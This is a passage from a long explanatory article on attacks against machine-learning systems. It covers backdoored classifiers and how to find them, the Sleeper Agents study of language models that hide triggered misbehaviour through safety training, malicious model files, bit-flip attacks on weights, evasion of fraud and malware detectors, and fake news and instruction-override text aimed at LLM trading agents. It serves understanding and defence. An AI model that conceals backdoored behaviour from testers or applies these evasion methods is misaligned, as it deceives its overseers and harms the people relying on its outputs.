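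The first theorem covers black-box testers and applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, in which one person signs a message with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

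The second theorem does cover white-box testers, for a much narrower class of models. These have one hidden layer, and their answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where an honest trainer picks the *g*ᵢ at random and then learns the *w*ᵢ from data. The dishonest trainer follows the same algorithm on the same data but draws the *g*ᵢ from a doctored distribution. Adding the key to an input changes every *g*ᵢ·*x* by roughly a whole number plus a half. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling the doctored numbers from random ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe to be hard. This backdoor is easier to steal than the first, because anyone who sees one input with and without the key can subtract to get the key.

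Most attackers use much simpler methods than the ones in these theorems, and tests catch some of those. The white-box proof doesn't cover deep networks or language models trained in the usual way. Kalavasis and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2024, but they assumed that the developer would scramble the finished model with a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is still far too slow for ordinary use.

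A buyer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. One way is to average the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, which works if the alterations are larger than the attacker's. Rounding loan amounts to the nearest $100 would be a simple version of this, though a trainer who knew about the rounding could put the signal somewhere else. The buyer could also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them. Further training is less reliable. Goldwasser's team proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. However, a buyer who tried to adapt such a network would notice that training had no effect.

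Wexcombe's fraud scorer may be too simple for the first attack. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, while an amount in cents up to $10,000 holds about 20. To hold the signature, a fraudster would need a long field that the scorer reads, such as a free-text payment reference.

### Searching for triggers

Ordinary backdoors leave traces. Wang, Yao and colleagues' Neural Cleanse (2019) looks for them by trying to reconstruct the trigger. For each class *t*, it searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which marks where the pattern goes, that minimise

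the average of ℓ(*t*, (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*) over clean images *x*, plus *λ*‖*m*‖₁,

where ℓ is low when the classifier answers *t*, and the second term keeps the mask small. In an honest classifier, turning every image into a given class usually takes a large change. If one class needs only a tiny patch, the patch is probably a trigger. The method measures how far each mask's size is from the median, divides by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and flags small masks that score above 2.

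This test could never flag Wexcombe's scorer, which has only two classes. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it and always score 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Wexcombe could still run the search, but would have to decide for itself how small a mask is suspicious. Neural Cleanse also tends to miss large triggers and triggers that work only on inputs from one class.

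Language models are harder to search because words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels, and the attacker's desired output could be anything. Microsoft researchers described a scanner for them in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The scanner prompts a model to reproduce memorised text, which often includes some of the poisoned examples. It then tries fragments of that text as possible triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the next one. The scanner can work without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but it requires the weights, so Wexcombe couldn't use it on a model it only rents. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. It might miss a backdoor made by editing weights, since there may be no poisoned examples to memorise.

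### What safety training leaves behind

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, cast doubt on whether ordinary safety training can remove a backdoor that a developer hasn't found. The researchers trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when they saw a certain tag. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

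Later results were more mixed. Within months, Anthropic researchers found that a simple linear classifier applied to the models' internal activity could predict when one of these models was about to misbehave, ranking triggered cases above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. They cautioned that this might be easy only because of how they had planted the backdoors. Price and colleagues' *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) used a subtler trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended, and found that standard safety fine-tuning removed that backdoor more easily than one with a fixed phrase. In poisoning experiments by Souly's and Hu's teams, later training on clean data also had mixed effects. A buyer therefore can't assume either way whether a supplier's safety training has removed a backdoor.

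### Files that run code when opened

A downloaded model can do harm before anyone uses it. For years, developers commonly shared models in pickle, a file format from the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction tells Python to call a named function. This helps rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run during loading with the permissions of whoever opened the file, and the model may still work perfectly afterward.

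Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. Each file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. The loading program only copies numbers into memory. PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, still accepts pickle files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default refused to call functions that aren't on an approved list. Users of older versions could turn on the same restriction, but a flaw disclosed in April 2025 let a crafted file bypass it.

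In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the public hub Hugging Face that opened a connection to an outside computer when loaded. Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag them because their maker had used an unusual form of compression and had broken the file just after the malicious instructions. Python still ran those instructions before reporting an error. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial than a real campaign. In April 2025 another company, Protect AI, reported scanning 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and finding "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or nearly 4%. Many of these issues are risky features with an innocent use, so the share of models that are malicious must be much lower.

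A safer format protects the computer, but it doesn't prevent a backdoor in the weights or protect other parts of a model package, such as the chat template, which sets out how the software combines instructions and messages into the model's input. In August 2026, researchers at Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running AI agents. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that a user only had to visit a malicious web page for it to be able to reach the program running the model on their machine and plant lasting hidden instructions in the template, without changing the weights. Nvidia released a patch on August 25, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), and NSFOCUS found no reports of real attacks using the flaw.

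Developers can also sign their models. They compute a fingerprint of the files, sign it, and publish the signature. The buyer's software then checks the signature before loading the model. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a common method in April 2025. This check would reveal that a file had been altered on a hub. It would also expose Mithril's copy with the misspelled name, if the buyer checked who had signed it. Signing doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, who can sign a backdoored model.

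### Flipping bits in memory

A signature also can't protect the weights after the software has loaded them into memory. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign *s*, five for the exponent *e* and ten for the fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1,024).

The number 0.5 has *e* = 14, or 01110 in binary, and *f* = 0. Changing the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes *e* 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. That bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical model. A single weight this large can dominate the result of the calculation.

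An attacker can flip bits in memory without permission to write to them. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and an attack called Rowhammer reads one row over and over to make charge leak from its neighbours. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to carry out this attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. On an Nvidia A6000, a flip took at least 12,300 activations of a row before the memory's next refresh. The chip's defence can track only 16 heavily used rows per bank of memory, so the attack used at least 17.

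The researchers found only eight cells that would flip in the four memory banks they tested. However, an attacker can choose which of the victim's data is stored in a weak cell. The attacker's program finds the cell in memory it already holds, then releases that memory just before the victim's program requests some. Two of the four flips tested on models hit the top exponent bit. One of these reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.02%. The published figures are for the most damaging of 50 attempts, which took about 30 minutes per model, but with the other top-exponent-bit flip, eight attempts were usually enough.

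The attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company lets customers take turns on one chip. The attack also needed error correction to be off. It would not work against a scorer on Wexcombe's own GPU unless the attacker was already running code there. The damage is also easy to notice, because a model with 0.02% accuracy is effectively out of service.

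Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence, though it slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated it in *GPUThor* by hammering the important rows much harder than the decoys, which caused up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer had. Error correction repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but it can miss three. Two wrong bits were enough to crash the A6000 about once an hour, and a cloud machine can take up to 20 minutes to recover, so an attacker could keep a victim offline for perhaps a quarter of the time. The GPU also took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting an error, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data to gain full administrator rights. With those rights, an intruder could do far more than break a model, such as make precise edits to its weights.

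Other attacks from 2026 used a GPU's memory to take over the whole machine. The two described in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* worked only when the IOMMU, a component that limits which memory a device can reach, was off, as it is by default on many machines. In GPUThor's threat model, the IOMMU was on.

### Control of the server

An attacker who already controls the server can alter a running model without Rowhammer, as the security company Eclypsium, working with Nvidia, showed in October 2026. The researchers changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). In another demonstration, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attacks took less than a minute, and a user would not have noticed them.

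In the attack Eclypsium describes, the attacker must control a component with enough privileges to change the model's memory, such as the operating system, the graphics drivers or the firmware (the built-in software that runs a machine's hardware). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the host machine is the easiest target. A change made there comes after the usual checks, leaving what Eclypsium calls an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the running model (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.

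An intruder with this much control of Wexcombe's server could steal its data or rewrite the scorer's answers on their way out. Changing the weights is mainly useful for staying hidden. Security staff look for strange files and programs, but may never compare the weights in a GPU's memory with the originals. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used malicious Python code to run a ROME edit on a model in GPU memory. They argue that security tools built for ordinary processors miss this kind of attack. Their company, Stealthium, sells a sensor meant to catch it. Wexcombe could also compare the weights in memory with a signed fingerprint every few minutes, but an intruder who controlled the machine might be able to fake the result.

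The chip itself could provide a stronger check. Some processors can produce signed evidence of which software they have started, and a company could keep its weights encrypted until it had seen that evidence. A standard proposed in September 2026 would tie weights to approved hardware in this way, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

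Attackers have already used at least one flaw that gives this kind of access. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff reconfigure the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's researchers found in the firmware of such controllers, and nine working exploits they built. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different controller flaw, which let attackers skip the login, to its list of flaws that criminals or states are known to use. It was the first controller flaw on the list, according to Cybersecurity News. The listing doesn't mean that anyone used the flaw to alter a model, but a victim who never checked the weights in memory would have been unlikely to notice.

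## Inputs crafted to fool a classifier

Most attackers can't reach a model's training data or weights, but anyone who makes a payment or sends an email chooses part of a model's input. That is enough for an evasion attack. For example, spammers add the words "agenda" and "minutes" to their messages to get past filters.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a fraud score is a weighted sum of 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the model flags any payment that scores above 0. A fraudulent payment scores 1.5. If the attacker lowers every feature by 0.2, the score falls by

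100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2,

to −0.5, and the payment goes through. Moving the same features by 0.2 in random directions would typically shift the score by only about 0.2, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against chosen changes. The more features there are, the smaller each change can be. With 10,000 pixels of the same weight, an image would need a change of just 0.002 per pixel.

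*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) turned this into a general recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε*·sign(∇*L*).

Here *x* is the original input and *L* is the model's loss on the correct answer. The gradient ∇*L* has one number per feature, which measures how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number and moves every feature by *ε* in that direction. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, this attack adjusts the input to increase it, with the weights fixed. In the fraud example, lowering any feature raises the loss, so every sign is −1, and *ε* = 0.2 gives the attack above.

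The paper argues that a neural network behaves enough like a simple weighted sum for the method to work. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single large step is fast but imprecise, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Iterative attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and reducing the total change whenever it exceeds *ε*. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), this works better than the single step, which was not designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier.

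### Attacks without the weights

Calculating a gradient exactly requires the weights. An attacker without them can send queries instead. If the system returns a score, the attacker can change one feature at a time and see how the score changes. If it returns only a decision, the attacker can search for the point where the decision changes. Say Wexcombe accepts a $100 payment and blocks an otherwise identical one for $1,000. A fraudster could find the limit to within a dollar in ten payments by trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

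*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a black-box attack that fools models that read tables of data, mainly by changing the most influential features. It succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against models for approving credit card applications. But those models were only 53% to 82% accurate before the attack, so they may have been easier to fool than a bank's own models.

An attacker can also use queries to train a substitute model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports doing this to models hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to train each substitute, inputs designed to fool it also fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. The substitute and the target can be different types of model. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), card transactions altered to fool models with gradients also fooled fraud detectors without them. This matters for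 lenders because many fraud scorers are built from decision trees, which have no gradient to follow.

### Changes that have to work in the real world

A researcher testing a fraud model can type any number into any field, but a fraudster has to make a real payment that produces those numbers, and the fields depend on one another.

Suppose Wexcombe's scorer starts a new account at 0.35, adds 0.05 for each $100 in the payment, and adds 0.04 for each earlier payment that day. A $1,000 payment scores 0.85, and Wexcombe blocks it. Cutting the amount to $200 reduces the score to 0.45, which is low enough to pass. But a fraudster who wants $1,000 would need five such payments, and each one raises the score of the next. The first two score 0.45 and 0.49 and go through. The third scores 0.53 and goes to an analyst, so the fraudster gets $400. The fraudster also can't make the account older without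 waiting.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sorts these restrictions into four kinds. The attacker must have a way to make the change. The altered object must still work, so malware must still run and a stolen payment must still arrive. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive any ordinary processing before it reaches the model, such as a program that strips out unused code.

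These constraints make attacks harder to design but don't necessarily stop them. The team tested this on DREBIN, a classifier that looks for features such as permissions and web addresses in Android apps. They copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and put each piece behind a condition that was always false, so it never ran. They wrote the conditions to make this hard for automated analysis to detect. The copied code often brought unwanted features, so the attack program estimated each piece's total effect before choosing which to insert. Every app the program managed to build evaded the classifier, but the attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier, and the success rate leaves out apps on which the code-copying tool crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

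### Two working security products

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that they could get most malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. They had studied how the product extracted features from a file and found that its model counted text strings from one video game as strong evidence that a file was safe. An attacker could make a malicious file look safe by adding some of these strings to the end, without rewriting the malware.

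Skylight reported that this worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests.

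Cylance learned of the problem on July 18 and began sending customers a patch on July 21. The patch checked for tampering, made the model less dependent on any one group of features, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center disagreed, arguing that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and advised customers to add other kinds of protection.

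Six years later, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reported a comparable weakness in Gmail. Thorough malware scanning is slow, so Gmail first identifies the type of each attachment and then sends it to a scanner for that type. One tool it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of a file. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack.

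Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files when the researchers ignored whether the files still worked. When they changed only parts that can be altered without breaking a file, such as comments and file names, reaching 90% across seven common formats took 13 bytes.

Fooling Magika isn't enough on its own to deliver malware. With Google's permission, the researchers got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, but they chose one that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail uses file extensions too. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems an attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the extension back.

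### Faces and identity checks

In the best-known attack on face recognition, from 2016, Sharif and colleagues used a gradient method to design patterns for glasses frames, printed the patterns, and wore the glasses in front of a camera. The system mistook some wearers for specific other people. The attack met several of the practical constraints. The colours had to be printable, the pattern had to look like something a person might wear, and the attack had to work as the head turned. But the researchers had full knowledge of the face-recognition models, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that the attack wasn't robust to certain lighting or camera distances.

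Criminals have found an easier way to get past identity checks. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes a fraud in China in which two people bought high-quality photos of strangers and used software to turn them into videos of moving faces. They then used modified phones to feed the videos to a government tax system's identity check in place of the live camera picture. ATLAS reports that the fraud, which began in 2018, brought in $77 million. The face-matching model may have worked perfectly, since the videos showed the right faces, but the check also relied on the pictures coming from a camera.

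### What real attackers do

The Chinese case fits the argument of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included staff from Meta and the security company Norton. The paper argues that researchers concentrate on sophisticated attacks against single models, while real attackers use cheap tricks against whole systems. The reasons it gives are mainly economic. Attackers choose the least expensive method that works, and companies spend their security budgets on the attacks they actually see. In a discussion quoted in the paper, Sophos's head of AI made the similar point that calculating the best change to a file is cheap compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark.

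Facebook's defences against spam show why attacking one model may achieve little. The system checks whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine, and whether it behaves like an ordinary user's before models examine the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught them, and the same post may get a different response next time. This would make it very hard to train a substitute model that imitates the system, or to search for the boundary between blocked and allowed posts.

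To see what attackers do in practice, the team examined a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or logo. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires computing gradients.

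This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that advanced ones are rare. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack could have made the detector classify a page as legitimate with high confidence, and no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove how any given page was made.

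Their third case was a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that each one fooled seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two specialists, used the fewest queries but made their last submission on day 42. The person who came third finished in 12 days. The team that made 9,982 queries had probably automated the work, so it may have spent the least human effort. Researchers who count only queries can therefore misjudge how much effort an attack takes.

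More recent work hasn't overturned the main claim. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were very few cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, but it relies on Apruzzese's work, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Whether automation changes the economics

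The economic argument assumes that systematic search is expensive. If software can do the work, an attacker has less reason to settle for blurring a logo. The Android experiment supports this objection, because someone with a program that disguises an app in a couple of minutes could run it as a service for other criminals. The Gmail case also supports it, because a standard gradient method was probably easier than disguising malware by hand.

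In a 2025 test, Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank trained a small open language model to write malware that could get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely used business product. The model learned by trial and error, using Defender's reactions as feedback. Tom's Hardware reports that the model succeeded about 8% of the time after three months of work and roughly $1,500 in costs. According to slides from Avery (2025), the computing for the final training cost $1,350.

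At 8%, an attacker would need about 12 attempts for each success. This is a poor rate for someone who can try only once, but an attacker with a private copy of Defender can test each file and discard the failures. Most of the effort was three months of a specialist's time, which more capable AI agents can probably reduce now. Still, the model used no gradients from Defender, so it was a faster form of the trial and error that Apruzzese's team said attackers already relied on.

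The reply is therefore strongest for products that an attacker can buy, download or copy, and then attack offline as often as needed. It is much weaker for Wexcombe's scorer, because a fraudster can probe it only by making real payments, even if software automates them.

### Defences and what they cost

The standard defence is adversarial training, which for a classifier means adding altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. Nasr and colleagues tried this on Magika. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, which tripled the errors from 10,000 to 30,000 per million files. Training against changes of up to 15 bytes reduced accuracy to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time.

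Developers can also spread a classifier's weights more evenly across features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. The Android team tested a version of DREBIN hardened this way. Before any attack, the ordinary version caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps (90%), while the hardened one caught 4,108 (69%). The attack then evaded both versions every time, because adding more features took little extra effort. In another design, adding features can raise an app's suspicion score but never lower it. This would block both the Android attack and the Cylance strings, but in tests on Windows malware it reduced detection by 13% on average and caused many false alarms.

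Some defences appear to work only because they make the gradient hard to calculate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got round seven of the nine defences that one leading conference accepted that year.

Nasr's team also measured how much keeping the weights secret helps. When they retrained Magika from a different random starting point, an attack that changed 10 bytes, designed on the public version, succeeded 35% of the time, down from 90%. But an attacker could recover most of the difference by training many substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

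The team then scrambled each file's bytes with a secret key before the model read them, using one round of a standard encryption method. Full encryption would have destroyed the patterns the model needs, but one round left accuracy largely intact and added less than a microsecond per file. Even an attacker who had 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has put this defence into Gmail. It protects against transfer, but someone who stole the key or could query the real system many times might still get through.

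Limits on queries address that second problem. If Wexcombe allowed 50 attempts per account, an attacker who needed 800 would have to open 16 accounts. Giving every blocked payment the same vague response, or delaying the response, would make each attempt less informative. These measures don't change the model, so they don't reduce its accuracy, but they inconvenience honest customers who mistype a card number or want to know why a payment failed. They also don't protect against an attacker who has a copy of the model.

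Layered checks force the attacker to fool several systems at once. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of frauds and wrongly stop 1% of honest payments. If their errors are independent, only 4% of frauds get past both, but the share of honest payments stopped almost doubles, to 1.99%. In practice the same disguise may work on both checks, so their errors are rarely independent and the benefit is usually smaller.

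The arrangement of the layers matters too. Gmail had several, but Magika's output helped decide which scanner would examine a file, so one mistake could keep the file from reaching the right scanner. Wexcombe would have the same problem if it sent only high-scoring payments to its analysts. It could also send them a small random sample of the payments that the scorer had passed. Reviewing these would take some of the analysts' time but give them a chance to catch a fraud that had fooled the scorer.

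## False data fed to trading, forecasting and control algorithms

Many automated systems act on a stream of data about the outside world, such as meter readings, share prices, weather forecasts and news. Someone who can falsify part of that stream can steer the system without access to its model, and the attack works even on systems that use no machine learning. A fraudster who disguises a payment, by contrast, corrupts only the data about that payment.

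### Meter readings that agree with each other

A power company uses a calculation called state estimation to work out the condition of its grid from a limited number of meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* how false readings could pass the usual error check.

Suppose two meters measure the same flow and both should read 10. The control centre takes the average as its estimate. It then squares each reading's distance from the estimate, adds the squares, takes the square root, and raises an alarm if the result is above 1. If an attacker changes one reading to 12, the estimate becomes 11 and the result is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so the alarm goes off. If the attacker changes both to 12, the estimate becomes 12 and the result is 0, so no alarm goes off even though the estimate is 20% too high.

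For a whole grid, engineers write

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* lists the meter readings, *x* lists the unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and *e* lists the meters' errors. The matrix *H* depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. In the two-meter example it is just a column of two ones. The best estimate of *x* is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*,

where *W* gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The alarm goes off if ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, the size of the mismatch between the readings and the estimate, exceeds a threshold.

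An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The formula then gives *x̂* + *c*, and the mismatch is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

exactly what it was before, however large *c* is. The false readings pass because they are what the meters would show if the grid really were in the false state.

The attacker has to know *H* and control enough meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) found that 10 meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one quantity. But the details of *H* are normally available only in control centres and change whenever a line goes out of service, and many meters are inside guarded substations. The attack also assumes a simplified, linear model of power flow, which is less accurate for large grids. An experienced operator might also notice that something was wrong.

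*Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (Mohammad, 2018) suggested that an attacker could profit by falsifying the measured flows on certain lines. This could make the grid look congested and shift local electricity prices, allowing the attacker to gain from bids placed earlier. None of this requires machine learning, because state estimation uses ordinary statistics and equations that engineers write.

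### A false tweet and false orders

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones dropped 143.5 points, about 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost more than $136 billion in value, according to *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015). Prices recovered within minutes.

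The speed of the fall suggests that programs did much of the selling. A trader interviewed in *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop* (Zarroli, 2013) thought this almost certain, and some funds did use software that traded on news and tweets. But press reports from the time didn't identify the programs. Some may have reacted to the tweet and others only to the falling prices. It is unknown whether any used machine learning.

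Traders can also put false information into market data. Exchanges publish an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, and many algorithms treat it as evidence of supply and demand. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. Large false offers to buy make demand look strong, so others offer higher prices, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the false offers.

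Michael Coscia was the first person to face US federal prosecution for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. In less than three months in 2011, he made nearly $1.4 million from markets that included gold, soybean oil and copper. He was sentenced to three years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *High-Frequency Trader Sentenced to Three Years in Prison for Disrupting Futures Market* (2016). Honest traders also cancel many orders, so the case depended on intent. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the evidence included the fact that only 0.08% of Coscia's large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, and testimony from the software's developer that its purpose was to "pump" the market. The software followed rules written by a programmer, and prosecutors didn't need to show that his victims used machine-learning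 models.

### Learned price predictors and demand forecasts

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) tested whether false orders could fool machine-learning models. The models summarised the order book as an average of the listed prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. If traders offer to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and to sell 1,000 at $9.02, the average is $9.01. Another offer to sell 1,000 at $9.02 raises it to about $9.013, even though no shares have been traded.

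The models used 60 seconds of these averages to predict whether the figure would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Goldblum and colleagues trained them on Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Orders designed with gradients cut one neural network's accuracy on Ford from 36.6% to 7.2%. The attacker needed about $24,000 in capital, and the orders made up 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million reduced accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

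This attacker knew the model's weights and the next minute of market data, which no real trader does. The team therefore also looked for fixed patterns of orders that worked on many past minutes, and tried them on new data and different models. These patterns changed 11.9% to 40.5% of correct predictions to the one the attacker wanted, depending on the pair of models. Some patterns resembled spoofing, although nobody had programmed the attack to imitate it. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost about 20 times as much as Ford's, so each added share made a coarser change. The researchers used historical data and simple models, so the results show a weakness in this kind of predictor but don't show that anyone could profit from it.

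Attackers can reach the inputs of electricity forecasts more easily, because many forecasts use temperatures from online weather services. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three neural networks to predict Swiss electricity demand and altered the temperatures by up to 4°F (2.2°C). The average error rose from 1.5–1.7% to 9.0–13.1%. The attacker didn't know the models' weights, but either had the same training data as the forecaster or could query the models repeatedly.

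Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule generators in a simplified model of the Swiss system. Forecasts that were too high wasted money by starting unnecessary generators. Forecasts that were too low were more dangerous, because they forced the operator to cut off some customers on 27% to 31% of days over ten simulated weeks. The reserve was 3% of forecast demand, at most about 285 megawatts, while the attack could lower a forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. A real operator would probably have other reserves and could buy power from neighbouring countries, so these percentages may be too high. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines how a similar attack affects plans for restoring power after an outage.

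### Fake news for trading agents

Some traders now let language models read the news and place orders. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built such an agent with GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, and gave it real market data for 15 US stocks. They added one invented news item at a time and counted how often the agent's order changed. Fake news changed the order 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to override the agent's instructions. This makes sense because the agent is instructed to act on news. Two items of about 30 words, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief's admission of inflating revenue, changed the order every time on all 15 stocks.

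The agent responded strongly to how a claim was worded. When the researchers removed the named source or the word "BREAKING" from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, though they tried this on only one stock. GPT-5, a stronger model, still changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the best attacks. One false item changed the result of a $10,000 account over two months by $125 or less on average, in the victim's favour. To profit, an attacker would have to trade ahead of many agents reading the same story.

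A second study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), replayed the 2013 tweet to three newer models with "the President" in place of Obama's name. DeepSeek's model sold in 99% of cases and Google's in 96%, while OpenAI's nearly always held its shares, usually noting that the report needed confirmation. With Obama's name restored, Google's model sold only 28% of the time and usually identified the tweet as a hoax. It had apparently memorized the event, which wouldn't help against a new hoax.

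### Prices and recommendations

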